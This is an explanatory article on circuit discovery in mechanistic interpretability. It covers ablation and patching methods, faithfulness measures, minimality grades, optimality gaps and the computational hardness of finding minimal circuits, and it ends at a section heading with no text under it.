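# Optimality gaps and non-uniqueness in circuit discovery for neural networks

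## What circuit discovery is and how a circuit is tested

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network, called a circuit, that reproduces one of the network's behaviours. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks from their components. Nobody can yet explain everything a language model does at once, so researchers pick one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the components and connections responsible for it. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. Since 2023, much of the search has been automated.

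A circuit is useful only as a stand-in for the whole model. It is called faithful if its behavior closely matches the model's. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit, since a simplified model that behaves differently from the original can lead to wrong conclusions about the original. Whether a circuit counts as faithful depends heavily on how one measures the match.

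### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each component, either an attention head or an MLP block, computes an output from the stream and adds it back. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, process each token separately. Finally, the model converts the stream at the last token into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities.

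Because components only ever add to the stream, its content at any point is a sum of everything that came before. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component *i* as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded input text. Each term in the sum is a separate connection, an edge from *j* to *i*. A head in the ninth layer thus has edges from every component in the first eight, and not only from its neighbours. The components and edges together form the computational graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it.

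Researchers have done most of their circuit work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in its graph. Of these, 31,320 lead into attention heads, each of which has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. Another 1,014 edges lead into MLP blocks, and 157 lead into the output.

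These totals depend on how finely the graph is drawn, so a circuit's size means little unless the graph is specified. Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and heads, but its graph in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has only 11,467 edges, mainly because each head there has one input instead of three. A finer graph could treat single neurons, or each component at each token position, as nodes.

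### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task introduced by *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher and its probability was 49%.

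Activation patching shows which components carry the information behind that answer. It requires a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in the feature of interest. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is then a repeated name, and the model rates the two about equally. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".
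2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activation (the output vector) of each component.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the activation of one attention head with its stored value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and record the logit difference once more.

If the difference falls sharply, the head was passing on information that depended on the repeated "John". If it hardly changes, either the head plays no part or something else compensated for the loss.

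A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Some parts of GPT-2 small presumably determine that the next word should be a name, but both prompts call for a name, so patching those parts changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of the IOI prompt and which components each one reveals. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer, which reveals the components that track which person is the indirect object. Changing all the names is a broader test, suited to checking that a proposed circuit contains everything the task needs.

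Researchers can patch a whole component or a single edge. Overwriting a component's output changes the input of every later component. Patching an edge sends the stored value to only one later component while the others still receive the original, which makes the experiment more specific.

### Zero, mean and interchange ablation

Overwriting an activation in order to remove its information is ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement value.

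Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is not a neutral value if the activation was never zero during training. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. For IOI, the reference prompts were sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and loses what varies, such as which name it is.

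Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation, replaces the component's value with the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, as in the patching procedure above. Its advantage is that the replacement is a value the component takes on some input.

The choice of ablation method affects which edges a circuit needs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. The program outputs the share of "x" characters seen so far. One edge in the network supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Interchange ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit the edge, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. The two methods give different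 circuits, neither of which is wrong. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for producing a name, and mean ablation if that mechanism can be taken for granted.

### Removing a component and keeping only it

The patch described so far removes information from a working run, which tests whether a component is necessary. The opposite patch tests whether a component is sufficient, by inserting its clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt and checking whether the answer returns. The two tests can easily give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simple case with two components, A and B. If the model needs both, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one has no effect, so a researcher who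 relies on removal will conclude that neither matters.

This second case occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The reverse error is to conclude too much from a successful patch. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often call a set of components that shifts the output "the" mechanism, although such an experiment doesn't show that the set is necessary or unique.

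To test a whole circuit, researchers keep it and ablate everything else. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, each edge *e* from component *u* to component *v* has a value $i_e$, equal to 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. The input to *v* becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt; with none, it is the model on the corrupted one. Information specific to the clean prompt can reach the output only along the circuit's edges. A looser test retains all the outgoing edges of any component that the circuit uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so it matters which version a study reports.

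The best-known circuit tested this way is the one Wang and colleagues found by hand for IOI, which has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two more classes, previous token heads and induction heads, help to detect the repetition. Backup name movers take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing, and negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right answer. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the often quoted faithfulness of 87%.

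### Measures of faithfulness

That percentage comes from one of three measures in common use. The first is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. To make it comparable across tasks, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, rescale it:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference between the two answers. A score above 1 is possible and is a warning sign. When Miller and colleagues retested the 2022 IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, its median score rose well above 1. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so an average close to the full model's can come from overshooting on some prompts and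 undershooting on others.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two probability distributions over the entire vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p_N(y)\,\log\frac{p_N(y)}{p_C(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The third is task accuracy, the share of prompts that the circuit gets right. For IOI, "right" usually means only that "Mary" scores higher than "John".

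A calculation with the IOI averages shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that on some prompt the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% with a logit difference of 3.56. "John" then has about 1.4%, and all other words share the remaining 49.6%. Now take a circuit that cuts the probability of both names to a tenth and spreads the surplus over the other words in proportion to their original probabilities. "Mary" now has 4.9% and "John" 0.14%. Their ratio is unchanged, so the logit difference is still 3.56 and the prompt still counts as correct. However, the KL divergence is about 0.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because the other words now hold 95% of the probability. Any word that had more than about 2.6% in the full model would now outrank "Mary", and the circuit might well not produce a name.

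Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know only how the model chooses between two names may not care about the rest of the vocabulary, and KL divergence will penalise a circuit for differences unrelated to that choice. But the logit difference gives no reason to keep components that work against the right answer. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) could not recover the negative name movers when their algorithm optimised logit difference, and recovered them under KL divergence only at very strict settings. Mueller and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" covers two legitimate aims, finding what helps performance and finding everything that affects it, and they score the two separately.

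### The search as an optimisation problem

Once the graph, the prompts, the ablation and the measure are fixed, circuit discovery becomes a well-defined problem. Let |*C*| be the number of edges in a circuit and *D*(*C*) its average divergence from the full model. One can ask for the smallest circuit that is faithful enough,

$$\min_C |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(C) \le \varepsilon$$

or for the most faithful circuit of a given size,

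$$\min_C D(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |C| \le k$$

Bhaskar and colleagues state the problem in the second form. Neither ε nor *k* has a natural value, and varying them trades circuit size against performance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%. Because of this trade-off, Mueller and colleagues compare methods over a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards.

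There are far too many possible circuits to solve either problem by testing them all. Each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small can be in or out of the circuit, which gives 2^32,491 candidates, a number with 9,781 digits. Fixing the circuit's size in advance still leaves too many. There are about 4 × 10^38 ways to choose just ten edges, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Real circuits tend to be larger. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the hand-made IOI circuit, and there are close to 10^2,000 edge sets of that size. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards. CodeLlama-13B, the largest model to which Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method, has almost 3.9 million edges.

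Practical methods examine a tiny fraction of these candidates. They prune edges one at a time, rank them by gradients or train a mask over all of them, and then return a single circuit. This leaves open how far that circuit is from the best one, in size or in faithfulness, and whether there is a single best circuit at all. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that a smaller version of their IOI circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one, which gave a reason to doubt that there is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the field has largely assumed a unique or nearly unique circuit for each behaviour without testing the assumption.

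## What would count as the best circuit

Measuring how far a circuit is from the best one requires a definition of "best". Researchers usually define it as the smallest circuit that passes a given faithfulness test. Even if removing any single component makes a circuit fail the test, the circuit may still contain a much smaller one that passes.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. All of them presuppose a faithfulness test, a yes-or-no rule such as "the KL divergence from the full model is below 0.1". From weakest to strongest, a circuit that passes the test is

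- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if the removal of any single component makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets passes, however many components one removes at once;
- smallest (the technical name is cardinally minimal) if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

As long as the empty circuit fails the test, each grade implies all the weaker ones, but weaker grades do not imply stronger ones. For example, a smallest circuit must be subset-minimal, because a faithful proper subset would be smaller.

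Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proposed quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, partly because a quasi-minimal circuit takes little computation to find. The property is weak, since a circuit of a thousand edges qualifies even if 999 of them do nothing, provided that removing the remaining one breaks the circuit.

The stronger grades of minimality take more tests to check. Checking whether a 13-edge circuit is locally minimal takes 13 tests, but checking whether it is subset-minimal can require testing all 8,192 of its subsets. Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, since a smaller faithful circuit may use edges that it lacks.

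### A network with eight faithful circuits

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The output is the XOR of the components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With the symbol ⊕ for XOR, the components are

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

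Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$. Only $v_1$ remains, so the full network outputs $x_2$. A circuit here is a subset of the components, with the others set to zero. It is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

Greedy deletion searches for a small circuit by starting from the full network, trying to remove each component in turn, and making the removal permanent if the circuit still passes. Removing a component $v$ changes the output from $x_2$ to $x_2 \oplus v$. Without $v_1$ the network outputs 0; without $v_2$ or $v_3$ it outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$; without $v_4$ or $v_5$ it outputs $x_1$. These removals all fail, so only $v_6$, which is always zero, can be removed. The search therefore stops at $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ regardless of the order in which it tries the components, although $v_1$ alone computes $x_2$.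 To shrink the circuit further, it would have to remove at least two components at once, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$.

This network has eight faithful circuits, ignoring $v_6$, which never makes a difference. Four contain $v_1$. Their other components must cancel, so each has both or neither of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and both or neither of $v_4$ and $v_5$. The other four lack $v_1$ and must compute $x_2$ as $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, which takes exactly one component from each pair.

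| Faithful circuits | Size | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} | 3 | yes | no | no |
| {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | 5 | yes | no | no |

All eight circuits are locally minimal, because removing any component that is not always zero changes the output. Five of them are subset-minimal, and one is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues present the five-component circuit as only quasi-minimal, but it meets their definition of local minimality. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because it includes the idle $v_6$.

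The same network also shows non-uniqueness. Three of the subset-minimal circuits, $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$, share no components. A researcher who found $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and tested all of its subsets would find nothing to remove, and would report that the network computes $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and combines them. The circuit $\{v_1\}$, however, copies $x_2$.

Adolfi and colleagues define necessary components as those shared by all minimal faithful circuits. This network has no such components, yet removing any one of the first five components from the full network breaks it. A researcher who ablated them one by one would therefore conclude that all five are essential.

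### Monotone tests

Greedy deletion fails here because adding a component can turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ passes the test, $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails it, and $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ passes again. A test that rules this out is monotone. Formally, if $\Phi(C)$ means that circuit $C$ passes, then

$$C \subseteq C' \ \text{and}\ \Phi(C) \ \Rightarrow\ \Phi(C')$$

Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotone test, one pass of greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returned $C$ although a proper subset $C'$ was also faithful, and let $c$ be a component of $C$ that is not in $C'$. When the search tried to remove $c$, the circuit without $c$ still contained $C'$. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed the test and the search would have removed $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in $C$.

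If the test is not monotone, a component that was indispensable early in the pass may become removable later. Repeating the passes until nothing more can be removed guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, which in the XOR network has five components instead of one.

Many tests used in practice are not monotone, usually because some components suppress the right answer and the test penalises deviations in both directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits that give the right token a higher probability than the full model does, because the neurons left out suppress it on balance. If such a circuit is just within tolerance, adding a neuron that promotes the token can make it fail the test, and then adding one that suppresses the token can make it pass again.

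Hadad and colleagues also construct a test that is monotone by design. A circuit passes only if it matches the model on every input in some region, whatever values the ablated components take from among those possible on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a component to a passing circuit fixes that component at its value for the current input. The test already covered that value when the component was ablated, so the larger circuit also passes.

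The proof requires that any mixture of component values from different inputs also counts as possible. This condition is hard to meet in a layered network because the early components determine the later ones, so no input will usually produce the early values from one input together with the late values from another.

### What monotonicity leaves open

Even with a monotone test, greedy deletion can miss the smallest circuit. For example, a network might have four components, where *a* picks up some information that can reach the output either through *b* or through *c* and *d* together. A circuit is faithful if it contains $\{a, b\}$ or $\{a, c, d\}$. The test is monotone because adding components never breaks a working route.

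If the search starts from all four components and tries *b* first, it can remove *b* because the circuit $\{a, c, d\}$ still works. Nothing else can then be removed, so the search ends with three components. If it tries *c* first, it can remove *c* because $\{a, b, d\}$ works. Removing *c* breaks the longer route, which makes *d* useless and *b* indispensable, so the search ends at $\{a, b\}$. In general, the result has three components if the search tries *b* before both *c* and *d*, and two otherwise. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 lead to the larger circuit and 16 to the smaller one.

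Monotonicity guarantees that both circuits are subset-minimal, so nothing can be removed from either. It does not guarantee the smallest size, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. If the longer route were a chain of 100 components, an order that began with *b* would end with 101 components instead of 2. Monotonicity also does not guarantee a unique answer. A search that always uses the same order, for example from the output back to the input, will return the same circuit every time without revealing that the other exists.

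### The optimality gap

The optimality gap measures how far a returned circuit falls short of the best one. If $C$ is the returned circuit and $C^*$ a smallest circuit that passes the same test, one can express the gap as a difference or as a ratio:

$$|C| - |C^*| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{|C|}{|C^*|}$$

In the XOR network the difference is 4 and the ratio is 5. In the four-component network an unlucky order gives a difference of 1 and a ratio of 1.5. Adolfi and colleagues use both measures when they ask whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a result within a fixed distance, or a fixed factor, of the optimum.

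Greedy deletion offers no such guarantee. Hadad and colleagues describe a family of networks in which one hidden unit passes on the input $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and $m$ further pairs of units each add and subtract $x$. Removing any single unit changes the output, so greedy deletion keeps all $2m+1$ units, although the first unit alone produces the same output. The difference in size between the two circuits is $2m$ and the ratio is $2m+1$, and both grow without limit as $m$ increases.

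Searches in trained networks can also return circuits that are larger than necessary. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested every subset of each of 19 small circuits from language models that he had trained further to make their circuits compact. Eleven contained no smaller faithful circuit. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough, a difference of 9 and a ratio of 4. These figures are lower bounds on the gap, because the tests covered only subsets of the returned circuits. In the XOR network, testing every subset of $\{v_2, v_4\}$ would likewise miss $\{v_1\}$.

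One can also hold the size fixed and compare faithfulness. If $D$ is the divergence from the full model, the gap is then

$$D(C) - \min_{|C'| \le |C|} D(C')$$

Both versions depend on one chosen threshold or size. To avoid this, Mueller and colleagues combine their measurements at different sizes into areas. One of their scores is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The other, which they call the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness:

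$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a proportion *k* of the edges, and *f* is its faithfulness. If $C_k^*$ is the circuit within the same limit whose faithfulness is closest to 1, the optimality gap as an area is

$$\int_0^1 \Big( |1 - f(C_k)| - |1 - f(C_k^*)| \Big)\, dk$$

Nobody knows the second curve for a realistic network. A CMD of 0, the ideal score, would require perfect faithfulness even with 0.1% of the edges, which may be impossible. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best achievable values are hard to anticipate. Their scores can rank methods, but the top-ranked method may still be far from the optimum. The areas also give little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want to find, because sizes below 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the horizontal axis.

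### Optimal relative to what

A circuit is optimal only for a particular graph, ablation, measure, threshold and dataset, and changing any of these can change which circuit is optimal. For example, the XOR network would have three smallest circuits instead of one if the dataset contained only inputs with $x_1 = 0$, because $v_4$ and $v_5$ also equal $x_2$ on those inputs. If the test required the right output on only half of the four inputs, the empty circuit would pass, because it always outputs 0, which is correct whenever $x_2$ is 0.

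In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, circuit size depended heavily on the test a circuit had to pass. They ran greedy deletion on the network's graph of 31 neurons. When the logit of the correct digit had to stay within 0.5 of the full model's, the circuits averaged 19.7 neurons, and with a tolerance of 3.0 they averaged 9.4. Requiring only that the winning digit keep half its lead over the runner-up gave 5.2 neurons, while requiring every logit to stay within 4.0 gave 25.6. Size also depended on the range of inputs. Circuits that had to match the model on all images within a distance of 0.005 of the originals averaged 14.5 neurons, compared with 28.8 for a distance of 0.05. These sizes come from a greedy search, and the true optima need not shift by the same amounts.

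Edge counts depend on the graph too. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges in Senthil Kumar's graph and 32,491 in the one described earlier, so a 500-edge circuit contains about a quarter of the edges in the first graph and less than 2% of those in the second. Comparing circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole components or single neurons also requires a rule for converting components and neurons into edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a rule from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which a component counts as all of its outgoing edges and each of its *d* neurons counts as 1/*d* of them.

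Changing the threshold can even reverse which of two models has the smaller circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one adversarially (on inputs altered to raise its error). Both still solved the IOI task more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then ranked each model's edges with a gradient-based method and counted how many it needed to reach a given faithfulness. At 70%, the normal model needed 512 edges and the adversarially trained one 1,000. At 85%, both needed 1,000. At 95%, the normal model needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained one only 2,000. The area under the curve was better for the normal model, 0.87 to 0.60, but the area alone does not show the eightfold difference at 95%. Elimadi does not count a subgraph below 85% as a circuit. This removes the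 reversal, but the comparison then depends heavily on the choice of cutoff.

### Whether the smallest circuit is the best explanation

So far "best" has meant smallest. A small circuit is a short description and is easier to inspect. It also permits tests that are impossible on a large one. Senthil Kumar could try every subset of a 13-edge circuit, but a 400-edge circuit has 2^400 subsets. However, these advantages don't show that the smallest circuit is the one the model relies on.

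In the XOR network, the components outside any faithful circuit cancel to zero. This is true of $\{v_1\}$, but also of $\{v_2, v_4\}$, which leaves out $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$. Cancellation is therefore no reason to say that $v_1$ alone produces the output. Only its size distinguishes $\{v_1\}$ from the other faithful circuits, and the preference for small circuits comes from the researcher.

Minimising a circuit's size also conflicts with making it complete, which means including all the components the model uses for the task. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) summarises the criteria that Wang and colleagues set in 2022, under which a circuit should be faithful, minimal and complete. If a model has two routes to the same answer, a minimal circuit omits one of them and is therefore incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language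 Models* (2025) describes such cases as OR gates. Either input produces the full effect, so adding the second to a circuit that has the first does not make it more faithful.

In *Sparse Transformer*, circuits of 20 neurons from a trained model reproduced, on average, 101% of the full model's probability for the right token over 16 prompts. Removing the same neurons from the model usually destroyed the prediction, but for 5 of the 16 prompts more than a fifth of the original probability remained. Evidently, other neurons supported the same answer but could not be detected from the faithfulness score.

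Hanna and colleagues suggest that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In the XOR network, requiring both properties would favour $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, which contains every component that affects the output. By that standard, greedy deletion found the right circuit, and its gap of four components matters only if the goal is to find the smallest circuit.

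The faithfulness score itself may also be unreliable. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 others. Among circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks, the better-scoring circuit agreed with the model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute this partly to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not receive in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well by handling these artificial inputs. In support of this explanation, restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected cases.

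Some of the disagreement is expected, because KL divergence covers the entire vocabulary while agreement depends only on the top answer, and because 100 prompts is a small sample. When Geng and colleagues made pairs by editing known circuits and used the same kind of ablation for both measurements, reversals on these four tasks fell to between 4.4% and 7.8%. They rose to 53.4% on one task when the score used zero ablation and the agreement test used activations from other prompts. The results can therefore depend heavily on the choice of ablation, but this comparison doesn't show which ablation is right.

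Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, treat size more cautiously. They trained models in which most weights are zero and measured progress mainly by the number of edges in the smallest circuit they could find, but they call this number "only a proxy for interpretability". For three tasks, they therefore spent about a day per circuit working out what each part did. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They tested the complete, unablated model on long lists, and it failed as predicted.

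## Why exact search is intractable

GPT-2 small has too many candidate circuits to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method finds the smallest circuit in every network. The number of candidates alone doesn't establish this, because some problems with exponentially many candidates can be solved quickly. For example, the number of ways to link a set of towns by road grows exponentially with the number of towns, yet a simple algorithm quickly finds the cheapest one. Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier version of the circuit problem that takes only a few tests.

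### Circuits of bounded size

The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks, and the components are single neurons. A circuit is a set of neurons and the connections among them. Everything else is deleted, which has the same effect as zero ablation. The circuit is sufficient if its output equals the network's. The basic question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons.

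Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. If the circuit only has to match the network on given inputs, the question belongs to NP, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it and comparing outputs. Adolfi and colleagues show that the question is also NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

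The proof reduces the clique problem, which is known to be NP-complete, to a circuit problem. The clique problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether some *k* people all know one another. The corresponding network has an input neuron, one neuron per person, one neuron per pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are present. There are *k*(*k*−1)/2 pairs among *k* people, and the output is 1 only if at least that many pair neurons are active. A sufficient circuit needs that many pair neurons and enough person neurons to activate them. It can have as few as *k* person neurons only if those *k* people all know one another.

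For example, suppose A, B and C all know one another, D knows only C, and *k* is 3. The full network has ten neurons: the input, four people, four pairs and the output. The smallest sufficient circuit has eight: the input, A, B, C, their three pairs and the output. Any other choice of three pairs, such as AB, AC and CD, involves all four people and takes nine neurons. Finding the smallest circuit therefore means finding the clique. This is easy with four people, but nobody knows an efficient method for large groups.

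### Matching the network on all inputs

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard. A network that takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236. The problem is now to decide whether there is a circuit that, for every input, gives the same output as the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of problems with this "there is, for every" form, which is believed to be larger than NP.

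Any problem in NP can be efficiently translated into satisfiability, a logic problem for which researchers have built solvers that often work well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers when the inputs are given. The version over all inputs has no such translation unless the two classes are equal.

The two versions can also have different answers for the same network. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a related problem, removing inputs instead of neurons. A fixed digit classifier read 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving them on all 4^16 combinations of block values required 15 blocks.

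### Shallow networks and small circuits

Real problems might be easier than the general case if the quantity that makes them hard stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in $f(p)\cdot n^c$ steps, where *n* is the problem's size, *p* is that quantity, and the exponent *c* does not depend on *p*. For example, if the task is to find a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000, an algorithm that takes $2^{10}\cdot n^2$ steps would need about 10^11, which is feasible. Trying every set of 10 neurons would take almost 3 × 10^33 tests.

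Problems that are W[1]-hard have no fixed-parameter algorithm, assuming a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP. Finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons, the weights, the biases and the circuit itself are all small. This follows from the clique network, which always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1, and whose biases and circuit size depend only on *k*. An algorithm that was fast whenever all these quantities were small would also find small cliques fast, and finding cliques is itself W[1]-hard.

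Limiting the total number of neurons helps only because it makes exhaustive search possible. The 31-neuron digit network that Hadad and colleagues used has about 2.1 billion subsets. Exhaustive search can also answer the narrower question of whether a behaviour persists when any few neurons are removed from a small chosen region. Testing every subset of a 20-neuron region takes about a million tests.

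### Approximate answers

A researcher might settle for a circuit that is almost the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues rule out several guarantees of this kind.

An additive guarantee would put the result within a fixed number *c* of neurons of the smallest circuit. Finding such a circuit is no easier than finding the smallest one. We can show this by replacing each person neuron in the clique network with a chain of *c* + 1 neurons, all of which are needed to pass the signal on. Including one person too many then adds *c* + 1 neurons, so a circuit within *c* of the smallest must include the smallest possible number of people. An algorithm with the additive guarantee would therefore solve the clique problem exactly.

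A polynomial-time approximation scheme would let the user choose any percentage, such as 10% or 1%, and return a circuit at most that much larger than the smallest. Such a scheme would also imply P = NP. For sufficient circuits, the theorem does not exclude an efficient algorithm that always returns a circuit within some fixed factor of the smallest size, such as a factor of two. The results do rule out fast algorithms that are right in all but a few cases, as well as randomized algorithms that are either fast and right with high probability or always right and fast with high probability.

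Activation patching is hard in the same way. The task is to find at most *k* neurons such that copying their activations from a run on one input into a run on another produces the first input's output. This is NP-complete for given inputs. The proof is a reduction from dominating set, the problem of finding a smallest set of nodes in a graph such that every other node is adjacent to at least one of them. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest size.

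### Counting circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether one could determine how common sufficient circuits are. If they are common, a heuristic is likely to find one. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and counting the sufficient circuits for given inputs is #P-complete. An efficient algorithm for counting them would also make it possible to solve every problem in NP and in $\Sigma_2^p$ efficiently. In the clique network, each circuit of the smallest possible size corresponds to exactly one clique of *k* people, so counting these circuits also counts the cliques.

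Even roughly estimating the number of circuits below a given size is hard. An estimate within a factor of ten, for instance, would still have to distinguish zero circuits from one, and deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. Someone who has found one small circuit therefore has no efficient general method for certifying that others are rare or plentiful. Counting only subset-minimal circuits is also hard, even with no limit on their size.

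### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

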